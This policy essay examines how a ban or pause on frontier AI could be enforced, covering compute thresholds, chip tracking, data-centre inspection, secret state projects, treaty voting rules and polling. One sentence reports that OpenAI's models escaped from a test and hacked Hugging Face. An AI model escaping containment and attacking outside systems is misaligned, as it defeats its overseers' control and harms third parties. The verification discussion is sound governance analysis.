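Until recently, outsiders mostly had to guess how much compute the best models used. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that public estimates were usually too high, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A ban on training above that threshold, which California's SB 53 uses, would have left most of those models legal.

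Four days earlier, David Sacks had criticised a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because it could burden smaller developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks said leading frontier models used about a hundred times that amount. Both statements could be true, because Kaplan was describing most Claude models and the largest may have used more. But a legislator who relied on Sacks's figure and set a limit just below 10²⁷ FLOP would have failed to cover nearly all the models Kaplan described.

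The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring compute. Plan A, for example, would publish new training methods on the assumption that governments were already monitoring every group of chips large enough to use them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

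Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He supposed that Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods had since become three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. At sixfold yearly progress, however, a threefold gain in efficiency takes only about seven months. Even if dangerous AI needed 10²⁸ FLOP rather than 10²⁶, the eight-chip limit would last only about two and a half years longer.

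### Data centres and the companies that use them

The campaign group ControlAI opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States, although it wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that companies would respond by investing in better methods, using the data centres they already have, or building abroad. They cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent model now costs $73. The cost has therefore fallen about 2.5-fold a year on average over the seven years since GPT-2 appeared, though some of that probably comes from cheaper hardware.

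A freeze on building data centres has a serious gap, because it would leave all the existing ones in place. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100s in May, enough to carry out more than 600 three-month training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. A freeze would still slow AI somewhat, because researchers need chips to test new methods as well as to train finished models.

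ControlAI separates superintelligence from its *precursors*, meaning the equipment, techniques and other resources that are critical to building it. Leahy and Alfour want each country to ban superintelligence immediately, even if no others do. Precursors such as chips and present-day AI systems also have military, scientific and economic uses, so Leahy and Alfour would regulate and monitor them through international agreements. These would take effect only when enough countries had joined, so that no country had to give up something valuable while its rivals kept it.

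This division makes political sense, since a country loses little by banning something that nobody has built. But Leahy and Alfour describe superintelligence as AI powerful enough to outsmart and outcompete humanity, and an inspector could not establish in time that a system fits that description. Inspectors would have to spend nearly all their time on the precursors, under rules that permit some uses and forbid others. Enforcing the ban on superintelligence would therefore depend on enforcing these more complicated rules.

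Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead. Their rules would cover any developer that spent more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute. They think five to ten American firms build frontier systems. They point out that governments already supervise banks and insurers as companies, partly because financial products change too fast to regulate one by one. They propose regulation and leave open how strict it should be, but a government could use the same spending threshold to decide which companies to ban from frontier development.

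An accountant could apply much of this test without knowing anything about reinforcement learning, and it would cover companies that used methods legislators had never heard of. But somebody would still have to define what a covered company must stop doing. Google uses neural networks to translate languages and predict protein structures, and a law that closed those projects would sacrifice large benefits for little safety. The spending limit would also have to fall as methods improved. If chip prices stayed the same and training methods kept becoming six times more efficient each year, matching a training run that costs $100 million today would cost less than $500,000 in three years, which many companies too small for the law to cover could afford.

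### Banning the research as well

The research ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want has a partial precedent in American law. Since 1946, the law has restricted information about nuclear weapon design, even when a private citizen works it out alone. But few people have an innocent reason to design a hydrogen bomb, whereas someone trying to make a medical model cheaper to train may discover a method that works just as well for a dangerous model.

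In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) try to draw a workable line between research on AI capabilities and other research. Companies would log what they used their chips for and report how much went to capabilities research. In one example, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research, while a company that is slowing down uses 20% for capabilities research and 51% to serve customers. They think determined companies could cheat the basic method, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

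An error of that size may be acceptable when companies have agreed to slow down, but it would be too large for a ban. If a company had a million H100s and inspectors misclassified 6% of its computing, the company could use 60,000 chips for forbidden work, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks.

A blunter law could forbid all research on training large neural networks, so officials would not have to decide what each project was for. Such a law would also stop a lot of safety research, since people who study how models learn to deceive often train deceptive models. A government could allow safety research in a few supervised laboratories, but officials would then have to judge which projects to approve.

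Existing AI systems complicate this further. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these systems, which are already useful for research. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what the law should do if a model above the threshold designs a better method and its developer uses that method to train a new model below the threshold. A compute cap would allow the new model. A research ban might prohibit it, but enforcing the ban would require tracing where the method came from.

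Even so, a research ban could be useful without catching everyone. If it stopped laboratories from hiring people to improve training methods and journals from publishing the results, it would help keep the eight-chip limit safe for longer. Limits on chips would support the ban, since Kaplan thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. The limit would last thirty years at a rate of 26% a year, which looks less impossible if most researchers have no salary or chip cluster to experiment on.

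### Who would revise the limit

California already expects to revise its threshold. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Department of Technology to report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The criteria in California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* are sensible for a ban too. Developers should be able to find out before training whether the law covers them, the test should be as simple as possible, and outsiders should be able to check the answer.

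The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power. They will have to pass another law each time they want to change the definition, and methods could improve several-fold while they debate it. Reason Foundation expects the threshold to need updating "time and time again".

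Companies will try to influence these revisions. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed SB 53, but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under a ban, however, companies would have far more to gain from a looser limit, and they could ask for one at every review. This weakens Kokotajlo's hope that a plain pause would be harder to capture.

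A compute cap near the frontier would therefore need repeated expert revision, and whoever revised it would have a lot of discretion. But choosing one number a year is a much smaller task than judging every new model, and a small technical committee could probably do it. The committee's hardest problem might be a lack of evidence. Ho and colleagues measured progress by comparing new models with old ones, but a successful ban would leave few new models to compare, and anyone still improving methods in secret would not publish the results.

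Legislators could avoid annual arguments by writing a falling limit into the original law. If the limit began at 10²⁶ FLOP and fell sixfold a year, after ten years it would be about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, an amount of computation that a good gaming computer can perform in less than a day. Someone would therefore have to decide when the limit should stop falling, long before it got that low.

Starting with a very low limit, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, is a better way to avoid having to revise it. By the table's estimates, a government would have roughly 4 to 13 years before eight chips could do the work in a year, and longer if the ban slowed research. That may be enough for people who want a pause of a few years, but a pause lasting decades would require suppressing research or repeatedly lowering the limit.

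Some supporters of a treaty would state openly that its purpose is to prevent superintelligence and begin by banning whichever precursors countries can agree on. They would add more as the first list proved too short. The Montreal Protocol grew this way, covering eight chemicals in 1987 and many more later. Its members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, without waiting for every country to ratify the change.

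An AI treaty could borrow that voting rule, which would make it much easier to lower a compute cap every year. Extending the list to new training methods would be harder. A chemist can identify CFC-11 from its molecular structure, and it does the same damage to the ozone layer whoever makes it. To add a training method, officials would have to describe it well enough for inspectors to recognise a slightly different version, and they would probably need help from the people who invented it.

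## Hiding and detecting violations

Supporters of a ban rely heavily on hardware, because most people could learn to recognise a hall full of AI chips, while even officials might struggle to identify a banned training method. They argue that frontier AI needs so many specialised chips, from so few suppliers, that a government would almost certainly notice a violation. The argument is strongest for the largest data centres and for chips that nobody has made yet.

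### Where AI chips come from

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three factories can run the process that most AI chips need. These factories print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each AI chip also needs a fast kind of memory that comes mostly from two or three companies. Other firms join the processor to its memory, test the result and build it into servers.

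These figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Under the treaty, monitors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan is an awkward case because few governments recognise it as a state. But it has let international inspectors into its nuclear facilities for decades without belonging to the nuclear treaty, and it could do the same for chip factories.

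The drafters also considered a blunter rule, a ban on making any new AI chips. Inspectors would then only have to check that the factories had closed or were making something else, such as phone chips, which are easy to tell apart from AI chips. The drafters decided against this because people could use new chips to run existing AI systems.

China is building its own supply chain, with Huawei designing AI chips and SMIC manufacturing them, so the United States and its allies can no longer cut off the world's supply by themselves. Inspectors would still have only a handful of factories to watch if China joined a ban. Without China's participation, the allies' control over their own supply chain would slow China down but not stop it.

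Controlling the factories also does nothing about the chips that have already left them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the number of frontier AI chips in the world at 20.2 million.

### From 140 megawatts to 11 kilowatts

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and the servers, networking and cooling around it roughly double that to 1.4 kilowatts. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Eight H100s, the most that Yudkowsky and Soares would let anyone keep unmonitored, need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower.

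The draft treaty sets the limit at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The training times in the table are the drafters' figures or are derived from them, and assume the owner uses the chips efficiently.

| H100s in one place | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have found it | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
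| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 140 kW | 4 months | Day 100 | Probably difficult |
| 16 | 22 kW | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |
| 8 | 11 kW | 4 years | Never | Legal without registration |

For all but the largest sites, the deadlines are close to the training times, so the owner of a hidden cluster would have little time to finish an illegal run before the authorities arrived. But the treaty gives members only 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, and its drafters evidently doubt that governments could meet that deadline, since the drafters' timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters.

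The middle rows of the table are the most worrying. A thousand H100s could break the limit in less than two weeks, and they need no more power than a large office building. Satellites help a lot in detecting sites of 10,000 chips or more, but much less in detecting sites of 1,000.

Chips also keep getting more efficient. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that AI supercomputers' computing per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 each year. After five years at that rate, the work of 100,000 H100s would need about 32 megawatts, down from 140 (140 / 1.34⁵). Better training methods would also reduce the size of the facility that has to be detected.

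Private researchers at Epoch AI have already tried to find the chips, using permits, company documents and satellite images, and looking for the cooling equipment that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch located the buildings that house 15% of the 20.2 million chips, and traced 78% of the chips to the company that owns them. Knowing who owns a chip is less useful than knowing where it is, especially if the owner wants to hide something. Governments should do much better, because they could demand sales records and send in the police.

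### Registering the chips

Under the draft treaty, each country would give a central technical body a list of its clusters, with the type, number and location of the chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. The country would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the list until inspectors had certified its destruction, since otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap.

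Officials would compare the lists with sales records from Nvidia, server makers and distributors. If a company had bought 5,000 chips and declared 3,000, they would send someone to check. They could also interview the technicians who install cooling systems, and pay people to hand over chips they no longer wanted. Owners of large data centres could leave their chips where they were, but owners of small clusters might have to move theirs into a bigger, monitored building and use them over the internet, as many companies already do with rented chips.

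Most of this is ordinary administrative work. Customs services and tax offices already compare what buyers declare with what sellers report selling them, which doesn't require clerks to understand neural networks. Smugglers have evaded the American chip controls on a large scale, but they could first buy the chips legally in other countries.

*How to Catch a GPU* points out that if governments control every new chip, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. If new chips keep escaping their control, they have to keep searching indefinitely, and the search will get harder as smaller clusters become dangerous.

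### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to establish what it is doing. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that this makes international inspection nearly impossible. He writes that nuclear weapons are partly controllable because they require special materials and big industrial plants, whereas AI requires commercial chips and software that anyone can copy in seconds. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers, he argues, looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast, and he says a determined person needs only a credit card and a cloud account to do it.

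A customer could pass off a large AI training run as a weather forecast, but couldn't charge it to a credit card without the company renting out the chips noticing its size. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments of text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4.4 million hours on an H100. The customer would have to rent 2,000 H100s for three months, which would cost about $9 million at $2 an hour per chip. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats computing power as a good thing to monitor because frontier AI needs so much of it that its use can be detected.

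To check how chips are used, the drafters propose first putting inspectors and tamper-proof cameras inside the building. Sensors could measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what each group of chips was working on, and inspectors would repeat some of the work to see whether they got the same result. Some American industries are already supervised this closely. The nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each nuclear power station, and slaughterhouses may not operate unless a government inspector is there.

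One of the simplest methods is for inspectors to connect chips with cables that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data for training than for running a model. An electrician could check the cables. Slow cables are less reliable against reinforcement learning, though, because much of that training consists of the model producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

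Other methods are more ambitious. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose attaching a device to every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre. Each device would record a *hash* of the data, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data even slightly. An auditor could later ask for the original data and check it against the hash, so the operator could not substitute an innocent record without being detected. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes combining similar devices with computers on which auditors would repeat some of the data centre's work.

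Nobody has yet shown that such a system works against a government that is trying to defeat it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* asks readers to look for flaws in the same design on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. In the LessWrong discussion *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a participant suggests starting with checks on how people run models, because checks on training are not ready.

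Chipmakers could also build controls into chips to make them report their location or block forbidden work. Scher and colleagues expect good versions to take another two to five years to develop. Current chips have security features that might support rough location tracking, but an owner could refuse to install the tracking software, and a capable government could probably defeat it.

The draft deals with this uncertainty bluntly by requiring operators to switch off any group of chips if inspectors can't tell whether it is doing something forbidden. Checking that a machine is off requires very little skill. But if inspection technology turned out to be poor, this rule could shut down a large part of the AI services that the drafters want to preserve.

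Existing models may also need monitoring. The drafters wrote that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new AI than whether an existing one is helping with dangerous research. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were obviously good enough for this to matter much. A year later, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI was already writing huge amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, though it had not fully automated their research. A treaty signed now would probably have to require monitoring of what researchers ask AI systems to do, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

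### People who might talk

A frontier project needs engineers, electricians and managers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They also quote the head of an Amazon research laboratory, who thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge budget to build a frontier model. Intelligence agencies could track 150 people fairly easily, and would probably notice if twenty of them stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town.

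The draft would let inspectors interview former AI researchers and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that people are obeying a research ban, starting with ways to find secret projects. It ranks them by informally judging their benefits and drawbacks, because no such ban has ever existed to learn from.

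Larger projects are much more likely to leak. Suppose that each person who knows about an illegal project has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 people and 63% for 1,000. The 0.1% rate is invented, and frightened workers may be much less likely to report. Biopreparat had thousands of employees but operated for some fifteen years before Pasechnik defected.

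### The chips that Plan A would miss

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published Plan A, a story about how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that trained AI would publish the size of their training runs and prove they were running the code they had declared. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt work in the other's data centres.

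In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares these rules with the controls on Xanax. He guesses that the chip rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent and make the industry one of the most heavily regulated in America. He adds that the American export rules of January 2026 already include similar measures, such as checks on the physical security of chip buyers, and that hardly anyone complained about dictatorship. This is a fair reply to people who call the chip rules Orwellian, but it is less reassuring about whether the rules would catch a government determined to cheat.

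Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A*, a summary of the plan, that the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the remaining 1.5% is 300,000, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days.

According to the plan's calculations, a secret project with that much hardware would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and says that members of the team had different intuitions.

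Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips because its legal AI projects keep advancing with far more computing power than a secret project would have. A secret project would start behind and probably stay behind. Under a total stop, the legal projects would not advance, so even a small secret project could eventually overtake them. A total stop is simpler to describe and makes each inspection easier, but inspectors have to find more of the hidden chips.

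The inspectors' job would get a little easier over time, because AI chips wear out and a violator could not easily replace them. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, about 105,000 of the 300,000 hidden chips would still work after ten years. Those could still finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four weeks.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argued that restricting giant data centres would not be enough, because researchers might discover a method that made AI superhuman on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict what researchers may publish and have the US and China place officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn about any such method, and each could secretly use it to cheat.

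### Phones, laptops and scattered chips

Someone who could not hide a large data centre might try *decentralised training*, which means training a model on many small data centres, or even ordinary computers, linked over the internet. Computers far apart exchange data slowly, and a phone or laptop has too little memory to hold much of a large model, so a thousand small machines achieve much less than their combined speed suggests.

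Alexander writes that the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that even that one used proper AI chips in different places. He cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. He says the Chinese government might conceivably recruit that many machines, but not secretly.

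This seems right for phones and laptops. At current growth rates, the world's consumer computing power would not double until the mid-2030s. If it were going to double sooner, Plan A suggests taxing consumer chips or redesigning them so that they could not train AI, neither of which would require anyone to register a laptop.

Scattered AI chips are a bigger problem. If a frontier run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, 0.1% of that is 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the draft treaty's limit. The drafters count separate groups of chips as one cluster if they work together on the same job, but inspectors would have to know about the connection. Many sites with 16 chips each would be legal on their own and very hard to tell apart from sites doing permitted work. But each extra site would need its own staff and equipment, and would give investigators another chance to find the project.

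### Countries that stay outside

The draft treaty has to cover every country that could build a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the blogger 1a3orn imagines a strict American ban after which some American AI researchers move to India and Australia. Washington cannot pressure either country because it needs their help against China. Between one and four years later, the world is back where it started, except that the United States has lost influence and the work is now happening in countries that care less about safety. 1a3orn does not expect exactly this to happen, but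 thinks something like it could.

The scenario is a good argument against one country acting alone for long. It is weaker against a ban that includes China and the chip suppliers, because India and Australia could not quickly build their own equivalent of TSMC. They could use the chips they already had, and perhaps buy smuggled ones, but they would struggle to keep up as those chips aged.

Kokotajlo disagrees with people who say America must wait for China. He told Lawfare he partly regretted writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before the two countries reach a deal, because he thinks a deal is more likely if the United States already has good rules at home. If he is right, a temporary loss of influence might be worth accepting.

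The drafters expect the United States and China to persuade most other governments to join. Members could buy chips and keep using AI, while non-members would normally get no chips. If a country refused to join and tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then move to "other means" of disrupting the project. That phrase is vaguer than Yudkowsky's wording about airstrikes, but it seems to allow them.

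Nuclear weapons have spread, though slowly. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the main nuclear treaty and built bombs, and North Korea joined, left and then tested one. The world has survived this so far. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside their treaty would be as dangerous as a full nuclear war, so they could not accept as many failures.

### Secret projects inside the agreement

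A government that signs the treaty can also cheat, and it can hide a project in ways that a private company can't. It controls the local police, can classify the site as a military base, and can order the electricity company to keep quiet.

Some secret government computing is already planned. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reports that the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips. By comparison, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025 contained about $7 billion of hardware. American spy agencies would be very reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into a facility housing such chips, and Chinese spy agencies would presumably be as reluctant to open theirs.

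Scher and colleagues would allow different checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic equipment and less access for foreigners. They concede that other countries might think this unfair. This would also weaken inspections at the places a rival government would suspect most.

If one country suspected another, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council must approve every such inspection unanimously, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Soviet Union had a similar veto over complaints about its germ weapons. A veto would at least alarm the other country, whose intelligence agencies could still investigate, but they might be unable to prove anything.

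*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges for AI agreements. China could still have a hidden data centre after a thousand clean inspections, though a single photograph of one can prove that it is cheating. The paper also lists a conflict between openness and security, because the more a country shows inspectors, the more they may learn about its military secrets.

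Koonin expects governments to cheat or withdraw whatever the inspectors find. He argues that countries keep agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice, and that many therefore broke their promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions. AI would be a harder case because it brings military power as well as money, and the reward for cheating would grow as AI improved. He adds that democracies would comply in public view, while authoritarian states could treat compliance as optional. The American spy agencies' secret order suggests that he overstates this difference.

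Koonin also doubts that any government could keep up its restraint for long. Few voters feel worse off because their country never built nuclear weapons, but doctors, farmers and patients would want the benefits of better AI, and he thinks they would be too numerous and vocal for politicians to resist. The draft treaty partly addresses this by letting people keep the AI they have and by allowing exceptions for uses such as medical technology. Patients would still lose whatever more advanced AI might have discovered, and the exceptions would give inspectors more hard cases to judge.

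### What nuclear inspectors can do

Much of the draft treaty is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, including a few hundred inspectors. Its regular budget is just over €400 million a year, and it spends roughly €150 million of that on inspections and related work, about the price of five or six thousand H100s. Scher and colleagues note that it monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

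An AI agency could start with a similar number of sites. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres use more than 10 megawatts, though many of them would contain few AI chips. Almost any large government could afford to watch them all. Far more sites probably have more than 16 H100s.

Much of a nuclear inspector's work is routine, such as counting fuel rods, checking that seals are unbroken and reviewing camera footage. As far as anyone knows, no country has secretly built a bomb with material taken from a site under regular inspection.

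The IAEA has done worse at finding sites that governments did not declare. Before the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings close to those that inspectors visited. Libya also hid a programme, which it gave up in 2003 after American and British intelligence learned of it. The IAEA got stronger powers after it missed Iraq's programme, but it still depends heavily on information from national intelligence agencies.

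Skilled inspectors can detect a violation, but that doesn't ensure that governments will stop it. In 1992, inspectors analysed samples from North Korea's nuclear site and found that the country had lied about how much plutonium it had made. North Korea then refused to let them inspect two more sites. Other governments failed to stop its weapons programme, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

Only some of the work of international inspection can therefore be done without much competence. Clerks can match serial numbers to a list and guards can watch a sealed door. But analysing plutonium takes excellent scientists, designing devices that a hostile government cannot fool takes excellent engineers, and finding an undeclared site takes a good intelligence service. A country too disorganised to run a licensing agency for AI probably can't do these harder tasks either.

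Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would do most of the difficult checking, and a weaker government would mainly have to admit inspectors and report its chips. The inspectors' job would also be easier than that of a licensing agency, which would have to judge whether a superintelligence would be safe when nobody yet knows how to do that. Inspectors would instead have to establish facts that somebody already knows, even if that person lies about them, such as whether a particular warehouse contains 5,000 H100s.

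## Passing a ban, keeping it and lifting it

A government has to pass a ban before inspectors can enforce it, and later governments would have to keep it in force. Most people who want a ban also want it lifted one day. A simple rule may make one of these steps easier and another harder.

### What voters choose

In an October poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it.

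Polls that ask about a pause on its own usually find a majority for it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place", and found 67% in favour and 16% against. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the issue, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. In the same poll, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third of respondents must have supported both, although one policy stops the work and the other lets it continue.

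The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives clearer evidence, because its pollsters made 1,007 likely voters choose between two policies at a time. The ban in this survey was temporary, covering systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice | For the ban | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
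| Ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Support for the AI ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to safety standards. The institute concludes that voters who chose the ban were mostly rejecting an unregulated industry. A blunt ban would therefore be harder to pass while a more moderate bill is available.

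However, the pollsters described the standards as guardrails that would prevent AI from escaping human control or helping people make biological weapons. Respondents were therefore comparing a ban with regulation that works. The argument for a blunt ban starts from the belief that such regulation would probably fail, and none of the pollsters asked people what they would want if their government was likely to handle the rules badly.

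Voters faced a simpler choice on 3 November 2026, when towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 data centre measures, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

These ballots did not offer guardrails as an alternative, so the results fit the institute's survey fairly well. A local ban is also easy to understand and enforce, because the council refuses permission to build. But Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A company could win over many of these opponents by paying for its own power and water, or build in the next county, and neither would reduce the risk of extinction.

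### Asking for something milder

Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, advised campaigners to ask for strict safety rules instead of a pause. Clare pointed out that the most effective opponents of housebuilding in Britain call themselves the Campaign to Protect Rural England. In the 1940s they helped to shape a planning system that grants permission rarely and often with onerous conditions. AI campaigners could ask for similar requirements, such as independent audits, environmental assessments and compensation for people who lose jobs to automation. If no company could meet the requirements, AI development would stop anyway.

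Clare's plan would halt AI with the sort of detailed rules that supporters of a blunt ban distrust. It relies on officials to refuse nearly everyone who applies for a permit, an assumption Alexander also made when he compared AI regulators with San Francisco's planners. A company with good lobbyists might still get a permit.

Readers of *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* also disputed the politics. One cited 2023 survey estimates that 51% of Americans supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it, while 70% thought AI should be regulated much as the FDA regulates drugs. The gap between support for a pause and support for regulation is smaller than Clare's comparison with housing might suggest. Another reader objected that successful campaigns against earlier technologies, such as nuclear power, had attacked the technology by name.

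A third reader thought that extreme demands make moderate ones look reasonable. The protest group Extinction Rebellion wanted Britain to reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2025, and the government settled on 2050. But ministers had asked their climate advisers about a net-zero target shortly before the group launched in October 2018, so the protests can't have been the only reason for the target.

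Some people who want a total ban also support much weaker laws, because they hope these will lead to stronger ones. If companies have to report accidents, the public may become more alarmed, and if officials keep a register of data centres, they will know where to look if Congress ever passes a ban. But after passing a weak law, legislators might decide that they have already dealt with AI. The evidence from psychology is not much help. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman et al., 1983) combined experiments on whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one, and the results were mixed.

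California is a more encouraging example, because OpenAI came to support strengthening SB 53 within a year of its passage. But the hack of Hugging Face probably did more than the law to change the company's mind.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) favour building up the government's ability to regulate over passing strict rules now. They would spend almost any amount on expert staff, information and flexible legal powers so that officials could regulate competently if necessary. In April 2026 they wrote that neither a treaty against frontier AI nor a moratorium on data centres had a realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. Congress has passed neither, as they expected, but they underestimated what towns would do.

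### A ban in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both kinds of halt. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wanted to stop construction to allow time for federal AI rules. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

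Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill combines a ban with a licensing system. Even the ban would need expert judgement, because the bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of several leading AI companies endorsed it.

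In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht worries more that a ban might nearly succeed. People who fear extinction are too few to pass one by themselves. They would need allies who care about jobs, the environment or the power of big technology companies, and those allies have larger lobbies. Leicht expects these allies to take a quick domestic victory before an election and leave the international treaty for later. Computing power, money and researchers would then gather in other countries.

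Leicht also doubts that radicals will help moderates here. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill, moderate Democrats attacked the whole idea instead of offering a gentler version. Within hours, some had called it "idiocy" and "China First".

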